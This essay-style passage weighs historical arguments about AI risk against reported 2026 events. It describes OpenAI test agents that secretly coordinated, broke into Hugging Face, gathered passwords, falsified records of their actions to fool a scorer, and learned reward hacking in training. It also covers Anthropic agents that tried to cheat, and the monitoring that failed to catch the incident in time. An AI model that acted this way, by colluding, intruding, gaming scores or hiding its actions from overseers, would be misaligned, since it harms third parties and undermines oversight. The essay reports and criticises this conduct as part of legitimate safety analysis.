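In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use tools to work through a task, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models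 and data, and got into its working systems. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among these. The agents rarely gave up, and when they were stuck they looked for ways to cheat.

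Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went to Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), had said that they went to look for answers, but within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They kept going because they had concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

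Yudkowsky's 1996 convergence argument assumed that a mind that knows what is right will be moved to do it. These agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted, so there is some evidence of what they knew. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on for the sake of its goal. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused, including one that wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't," and a few took steps to stop others from moving private data. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. A moral internalist could deny that any of the agents' statements were genuine moral judgements, but Hugging Face would still have been attacked.

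Some of this behaviour resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted from theory. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group later. The agents' behaviour fit the prediction about self-preservation less well, because some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, to learn something for the others. Bostrom had allowed an exception to that prediction for agents whose copies share their goal. Many of the volunteers also had little to lose, because the agents who recruited them looked for ones that had nearly used up their budgets.

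The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests, and every case they saw was aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

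### Where the behaviour came from

The agents had learned some of these habits in training. In one case of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to reach the original and copied it. It received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, and found that this sort of probing became more common as the run went on, as did unauthorised data sharing between agents.

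This counts against Railton's hypothesis, at least for this kind of training. Training made the model both better at its tasks and more inclined to cheat, because it rewarded both. OpenAI also says that reward hacks have become more complicated as its models have become more capable. But this doesn't show that intelligence itself makes conduct worse, since the same model might have learned better habits if the exercises had not rewarded cheating.

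The agents' conduct could also be changed. They lacked the standing instructions and filters that OpenAI gives to the models it sells. In a test devised afterwards, OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, and it fits the view that good conduct has to come from something besides intelligence. But a hundredfold reduction can still leave many failures when there are many runs. If one run in ten went wrong without these measures and one in a thousand with them (invented figures), a company that carried out a million runs would still have 1,000 bad ones.

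The upbringing argument assumes that builders will notice faults and correct them in time. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led other staff to the same activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI noticed the later activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

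Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had AI systems that read other models' written reasoning and looked for misconduct, like a simple version of the flight recorder that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, but it was not using them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke in. This method works only as long as agents write down what they are doing. These agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, although they went to great lengths to disguise the record of their actions.

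One episode with unusual models and broken tasks cannot show how common such behaviour is. The investigators did not have access to the model mainly responsible, and because there was so much material to read, they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. But similar cases have occurred. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Nobody can turn that number into a rate without knowing how many millions of runs went well.

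The attack shows that an AI system can plan and carry out a complicated operation even when it is able to describe that operation as wrong. It does not show what a superintelligence would want. These agents misjudged the scorer, got in one another's way, and never aimed at anything much larger than passing a test. A superintelligence would presumably avoid those mistakes, but the dispute is over whether it would also have better aims.

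OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards when it published its account on 26 August. Goertzel's 2010 plan depended on people stopping when the results were bad. OpenAI did stop some of its work, at least for a time, but only after its agents had broken into another company. It would have had no such reason to stop if a system had behaved well until it was too powerful to control.

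### Machines that repair other machines

Hibbard hoped that safe AIs would help to design their successors. In 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a modest version of this in a programme run by the AI company Anthropic, which they described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and reward hacking. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method and spent about half an hour training a model with it. The agent then received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

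The score is how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the new method closes. For example, a method that raises a model's score from 40 points out of 100 to 85 closes 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75 per cent. Across the ten failures, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They also improved results on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. To guard against an obvious way of cheating, the researchers rejected any method that noticeably damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

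For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20 per cent. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The best human proposal did far better than the average one, and Anthropic puts Claude's best method for deception only 20 per cent ahead of it.

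Most of the repaired models were tiny by the standards of 2026. A separate trial is more relevant to Hibbard's hope because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

All of this depends on a score that people can trust. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them already existed, unlike harder problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument still applies to whatever the tests leave out. The unseen tests reduce that worry but don't remove it, because people designed those too.

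The agents also sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4 per cent), but the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and might share the agents' blind spots, as Hibbard's inspectors might have. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents picked up their habits. The experiment shows that machines can cheaply correct faults that people know how to measure, but not that they can correct the faults nobody has measured, which would be the most dangerous ones in a superintelligence.

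The companies also publish assessments of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the company had judged the misalignment risk from Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, to be very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new properties of concern. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the fuller rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. His explanation, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, is that methods for making models behave are improving, but the models' capabilities are improving faster.

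Anthropic's assessment of its own models deserves some weight because it knows them better than outsiders do, though it also has a commercial interest in a low risk rating. But a model could pose little risk either because its aims are good or because it cannot yet do much harm unnoticed. A single rating does not distinguish between these reasons, and only good aims would still protect people from a superintelligence.

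### The optimists after 2022

The plainest modern claims that there is little to fear come from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a hostile article from late 2023, quotes its founder, Guillaume Verdon, as giving an AI catastrophe a "zero or near zero probability". It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying, "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it." The charge of complacency seems to fit these two much better than the enthusiasts of 2000, most of whom had discussed the danger at length and gone ahead anyway, but the evidence here is only short quotations chosen by a critic.

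Verdon's low figure may partly reflect what he counts as a catastrophe. He wants to reduce the risk to "life itself, as a whole", and he and a colleague write that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life. On that view, as on Moravec's, machines replacing humanity might not count as a disaster.

He bases his case for growth on physics. He holds that life arose because it speeds up the conversion of useful energy into waste heat, that intelligence does this better, and that a civilisation spread across the galaxies would do it better still. He concludes that people should go along with what he calls the will of the universe. Truthdig objects that what ought to happen cannot be inferred solely from what does happen. Even if the argument were sound, it would not protect people, because a machine that used up energy faster than humans do would have a better claim to the future. The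 convergence argument at least depended on a superintelligence finding out what was good.

Accelerationists also make a more practical argument. They say the best defence against a dangerous AI is a thousand good ones, so governments should leave the market alone and companies should let anyone use and modify their models. Hanson similarly hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. The July attack was not a fair test of this idea, because the agents were copies of a few models from one company, but it is discouraging. A few agents resisted, and far more joined in. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study from Anthropic, found something similar in teams that researchers had set up on purpose. The teams' solutions worked better than those of single agents but matched people's wishes less well.

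Other optimists sound much as they did twenty years ago. In his essay for Imagining the Digital Future, Smart welcomes self-improving AI as the start of an era when a "far more globally aware form of life" will help humanity. His hope depends on that awareness coming with a wish to help. The agents at Hugging Face give a reason to doubt that it will, since they were aware of a good deal.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

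Yudkowsky now defends nearly the opposite of his plan of 2000. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies grow modern AIs instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will have. Many different goals could produce the same scores, so they conclude that a powerful system will probably pursue goals that don't include people.

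The book extends the smiley-face argument to a whole method of building AI. Its claim is limited to superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding, though the title sounds unconditional. The authors want governments to stop the work everywhere, but not forever. Yudkowsky says in the online supplement that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

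The events of July 2026 support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. OpenAI's training produced inclinations that the company did not want, and it traced them properly only after the damage was done. But the book's certainty is justified only if the unwanted aims survive every attempt at correction, grow into aims that leave no room for people, and belong to a system that nobody can stop. The hundredfold improvement from ordinary safeguards, and the repairs by Claude, suggest that correction has some effect. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that correction works on systems too weak to resist it, and experiments on present systems cannot show whether they are right.

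### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, four veterans of the Extropians list met online to debate these questions: Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More (a designer and futurist) and Yudkowsky. Ray Kurzweil opened the event. The two accounts cited here agree on the main points. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a writer who says he is firmly in the pro-AI camp, and the Stellar Moments account is an unsigned summary of the recording.

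More restated the delay argument. He also asked why many AIs with different origins and training would all turn against people, and why they would not settle for a reasonable amount of what they wanted. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand aims, none of them friendly to people, would treat them much as an AI with one such aim would. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. The comparison also helps More a little, since Gates doesn't kill people for their money. Yudkowsky would say that Gates doesn't do so because he is human and lives among people who could punish him.

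The Human+ AI Project, which organised the debate, objects that images such as the paperclip maker assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. It has a point about rigidity. Six months later, OpenAI's agents picked up new goals from one another's messages. That flexibility contributed to the failure, and oversight detected it too late.

Sandberg took a position between the two. He accepted that nobody can prove a complicated system safe, but thought that several imperfect layers of defence might be good enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. If five layers each stopped nine failures out of ten, and failed independently, only one in 100,000 would get through. But defences can fail together, as they did in July, when the usual filters were off, the monitors were not running and staff had set aside an earlier alert, all in the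 same tests. The agents also searched for gaps in the defences, which does not happen in ordinary accidents. Sandberg conceded that the layers would fail eventually, and saw the practical question as whether people could build enough of them.

Vita-More argued for "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to an AI's preferences and both sides make concessions, as in trade. This might well improve relations with an AI that needed something from people, but it would do less with one that didn't, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2001 about allies who cooperate only while they benefit. "We've known each other for decades," she told the others. "We're not aligned." She was right that people can get along without sharing all their values, but none of the four could have overpowered the rest.

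Yudkowsky's politics had changed most. In 2000 he had wanted supporters to evade any law that regulated AI. He now described a treaty under which the United States and China would use conventional weapons to bomb the data centres of a country that broke the ban. More answered that the control needed to prevent AI everywhere would itself be a grave threat to human freedom. The dangers from AI and from such control are both real. Yudkowsky said the two sides differed in their predictions, not their values.

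The merger argument was the only one he partly accepted. He said he had some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can tell whether the change has worked. He imagined a hundred extremely cautious uploads altering one of their number, watching the result and proceeding step by step. In 2000 he had doubted that a mind's origins would matter once it had grown up. Sandberg, who has long favoured uploading, described it as slow, messy and expensive. It could therefore come before superintelligent AI only if the companies now building AI slowed down a great deal or hit an obstacle nobody has yet found.
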